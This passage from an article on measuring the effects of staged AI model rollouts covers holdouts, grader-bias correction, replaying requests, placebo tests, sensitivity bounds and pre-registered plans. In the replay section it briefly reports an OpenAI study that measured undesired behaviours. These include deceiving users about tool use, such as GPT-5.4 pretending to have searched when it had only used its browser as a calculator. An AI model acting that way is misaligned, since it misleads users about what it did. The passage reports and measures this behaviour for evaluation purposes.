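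The extrapolation can depend heavily on the curve fitted. Suppose the average resolution rate is 60 before the release, 61.5 with a quarter of customers on the new version and 62 with half. A straight line through the first and last figures predicts 64 after a full release, while a quadratic curve through all three predicts 60, or no gain. The method also assumes that spillovers stay the same over time. Cortez and colleagues suggest using customers still at their baseline to subtract other changes over time, but that works only if the release has not affected those customers.

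*Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) uses distance to look for unaffected units. Its study of US community health centres compares treated counties with never-treated ones outside a 75-mile exposure radius. An AI supplier could keep part of its holdout on separate servers with separate support staff. It could also upgrade whole server pools together to contain spillovers within each pool. As Xiong and colleagues note, randomising larger units leaves far fewer of them and reduces statistical power.

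### Holdouts, schedules and records

A lasting holdout gives every cohort the same comparison group and lets the supplier keep estimating effects after the last wave. The supplier should draw the holdout at random from customers who would otherwise upgrade, not from those who refused the version. A small holdout makes estimates less precise. With 1,000 customers whose outcomes are equally variable, holding back 10% gives a standard error 67% larger than an even split would, and holding back 20% gives one 25% larger.

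The supplier should fix the rollout schedule, and any rule for pausing it, before results arrive. Timing later waves by comparing upgraded customers with waiting ones introduces bias. A pausing rule based on the number of serious incidents among upgraded customers largely avoids this.

The supplier should log what each customer was exposed to, so that the analysis doesn't have to rely on assumptions. For each request, it should record the exact model, settings, system prompt, tools, servers and grader. For each customer, it should record the announcement, the onboarding and both upgrade dates. It can then exclude days when a fault affected one group, or identify holdout customers who briefly received the new version.

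The supplier can also correct for a biased grader if people check a random sample of conversations from each version without knowing which version produced them. In the earlier example, the grader passed 95% of real successes on both versions, but 10% of the old version's failures and 20% of the new one's. Rearranging the formula for the recorded score gives:

true share resolved = (recorded share − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

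This is (56.75 − 10)/0.85 = 55% for the old version and (61.25 − 20)/0.75 = 55% for the new one, so the apparent gain of 4.5 points disappears.

A long history on one stable version also helps. The World Bank blog Development Impact lists two statistical benefits, more power to detect differing trends and narrower intervals under smoothness bounds, which limit how sharply trends can change. It puts more weight on the extra time for a difference to emerge. The intervals narrow under smoothness bounds because more months help pin down the slope. Under a relative-magnitude bound, extra months can raise the largest earlier change but not lower it, so the identified set stays the same or widens. The extra months do strengthen the case for M̄ = 1. If the sizes of the changes are equally likely to come in any order, the bound holds in the first treated month with probability 3/4 after three earlier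 changes and 11/12 after eleven.

### Replaying the same requests

A supplier can remove differences between customers by sending the same requests to both versions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI do something close to this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations from an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Graders then count instances of 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical prediction differed from the rate after release by a factor of 1.5.

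Some predictions were much worse. Williams and colleagues forecast that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They found the main cause by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which should reproduce its production rates. Most of the largest errors appeared there too, so they came from differences between the replay system and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

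The same check is useful to any supplier that replays requests. The supplier should also generate fresh replies from both versions, rather than compare new replies with stored old ones, so that faults in the replay system can affect both sets. Agents need extra care because their tools act on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and similar records, an AI judge could barely tell the imitation from real use.

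Replays cannot show changes in customers' behavior. A perfect replay of old requests from the customer who began sending the agent more billing disputes after an upgrade would show the 4.6-point rise on the original mix but not the 3.9-point fall in the overall rate. A single replayed reply also does not show whether the customer would have accepted the answer or asked again.

Replay and difference-in-differences are therefore most useful together. If replay gives a gain of 2 points and the rollout gives 5, the supplier must explain the other 3 through onboarding, changed behaviour, spillovers or drift. The supplier's logs may show which is most likely.

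### Placebo dates and outcomes

An analyst can learn how much groups drift apart without a release by running a placebo test, which pretends that the release took place earlier. *Using did_multiplegt_dyn to Estimate Event-Study Effects in Complex Designs* (2025) describes software that makes each placebo cover the same length of time as the effect it checks. Cohort 1's effect in month 7 is measured over the three months since month 4, so its placebo covers months 1 to 4. Cohort 1 gained 1 point relative to the holdout in those months. The relative-magnitude bound with M̄ = 1 allows 3 points of drift by month 7.

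One three-month window is too little evidence to justify replacing 3 with 1, and cohort 1 has no four-month window to check month 8. A supplier with many cohorts and a long history could collect dozens of placebo estimates, though overlapping windows contain less information than the same number of separate windows would. Bach and colleagues calibrate their own method with placebos by calculating how influential a hidden characteristic would have to be to produce each placebo effect.

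Ordinary variation can exceed the effect of a new version. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour they tracked varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to system prompts during deployments contributed to this variation.

Historical placebos do not capture how the customers managers choose for a release differ from the rest. A supplier can measure the effect of this selection by having managers nominate a wave as usual, then waiting two months before upgrading it. If the nominated customers do not know they are next, any gain they make over the holdout during the wait comes from selection.

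The wait also lets temporary shocks fade. In the earlier example of customers chosen after a bad month 4, recovery added 8 points to the month-5 estimate. If the supplier upgrades them in month 7 instead and measures from month 6, recovery adds only 0.3. Waiting does not help when the managers know about an expansion planned for month 7.

A placebo outcome can detect disturbances that occur after the release. It should be an outcome that the new version cannot affect but the suspected disturbance can. Suppose cohort 1's staff answer phone calls without the agent, and their resolution rate rises by 2 points relative to the holdout's in month 5. Something other than the new version has probably changed at those businesses. But this inference fails if the new version frees up staff who then handle calls better. Finding no relative change in the phone resolution rate also would not rule out a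 rewrite of help pages that only the agent uses.

### A procedure for rollouts that were not random

Many suppliers will still let sales teams or customers decide the order. The following steps make the resulting bound easier to defend.

1. **Define the version effect.** State the model, settings and onboarding that count as the new version, the outcome and its scale, and the months of interest. Define the customers by what they did before the release. In a simulated launch in the teaching notebook *Product Launches and Feature Rollouts*, analysing only people who used the new feature gave an effect of 0.17 tasks per user, when their true average was 0.31. The feature had changed who used it.
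2. **Inspect each cohort before the release.** Plot its trend against a fixed comparison group, since averages can hide opposite drifts.
3. **Write down why each customer is in its cohort and what else it will receive.** Ask account managers what they know about the coming months. If a cohort mixes different reasons, analyse those customers separately.
4. **Choose M̄ or M before seeing any results.** Derive it from the selection rule, earlier releases and placebos. *State policy heterogeneity analyses* (2026) recommends trying several values, which the supplier can do while keeping one as its main choice.
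5. **Report a breakdown value for each cohort and month.** Put the chosen bound beside it.
6. **Name the threats that the bound excludes.** These may include a new grader, spillovers or an event without precedent in the earlier months.

The fourth step can change the conclusion. Suppose the supplier upgraded cohort 2 because of its low past scores, and managers chose cohort 1 after foreseeing half of the variance in the new part of its month-5 shocks. In the stationary model, M̄ = 1 is enough for cohort 2. If a fifth of each shock carries over, cohort 1 needs an M̄ of 2 for month 5 and 2.6 for month 6, when most of the shock wears off. The supplier rounds 2.6 up to 3.

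| Cohort | Month | Estimate | Chosen M̄ | Identified set | Breakdown value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | [2, 8] | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 | [−1, 11] | 2.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 1 | [4, 6] | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 | [3, 7] | 2.5 |

*New calculation for the invented rollout, with each cohort compared with the holdout.*

The two cohorts have the same estimates and breakdown values, but only cohort 2 has a clearly positive effect in its second month. Someone who saw the results before choosing M̄ could have been tempted to set it to 2 for both cohorts.

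Williams and colleagues show how to handle changes to a registered plan. They registered their forecasts and tests on 6 March 2026 and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Later they found an error that had weakened one of the baselines. Correcting it raised the *p*-value for that comparison from 0.006 to 0.047, and they advise against calling the corrected result confirmatory.

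For the sixth step, the supplier should also publish how the holdout changed after the release, so that readers can look for the comparison-group shocks that concern Leavitt. The supplier should take similar care when setting limits on anticipation of announced upgrades. Fenaroli notes that if all the observed pre-trends are close to zero, limits based on them will be too. The supplier could instead limit anticipation to a proportion of the effect.

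### The cost of waiting, and when to give no estimate

Holdouts and slow schedules withhold improvements from customers. Suppose the old version gives dangerous advice in 20 of every 100,000 conversations and the new one in 5. A holdout with a million conversations a month would receive dangerous advice in about 600 extra conversations over four months. If the supplier already has good evidence of that difference from replays, it should not keep a holdout merely to measure a gain in resolution rates. If it does not know which version is safer, a staged release also limits the harm if the new one is worse.

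The supplier should give urgent fixes to everyone at once. If a fix can be applied to both versions, the comparison can continue, though it will then be between the repaired versions. If only the new version can include it, the holdout should end, and the supplier can report effects up to that date.

A wide range that includes zero is still a causal result if the supplier can justify the bound. The supplier should report no causal estimate if it cannot justify a bound, for example because nobody knows why the early customers went first, or because the grader changed with the version and no old conversations remain to rescore. It should also report none if it cannot tell from the logs which version customers used, or if the release affected every possible comparison customer by an unknown amount. It can still publish each group's scores, the incidents and any replay results, without attributing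 the change in live scores to the new version.
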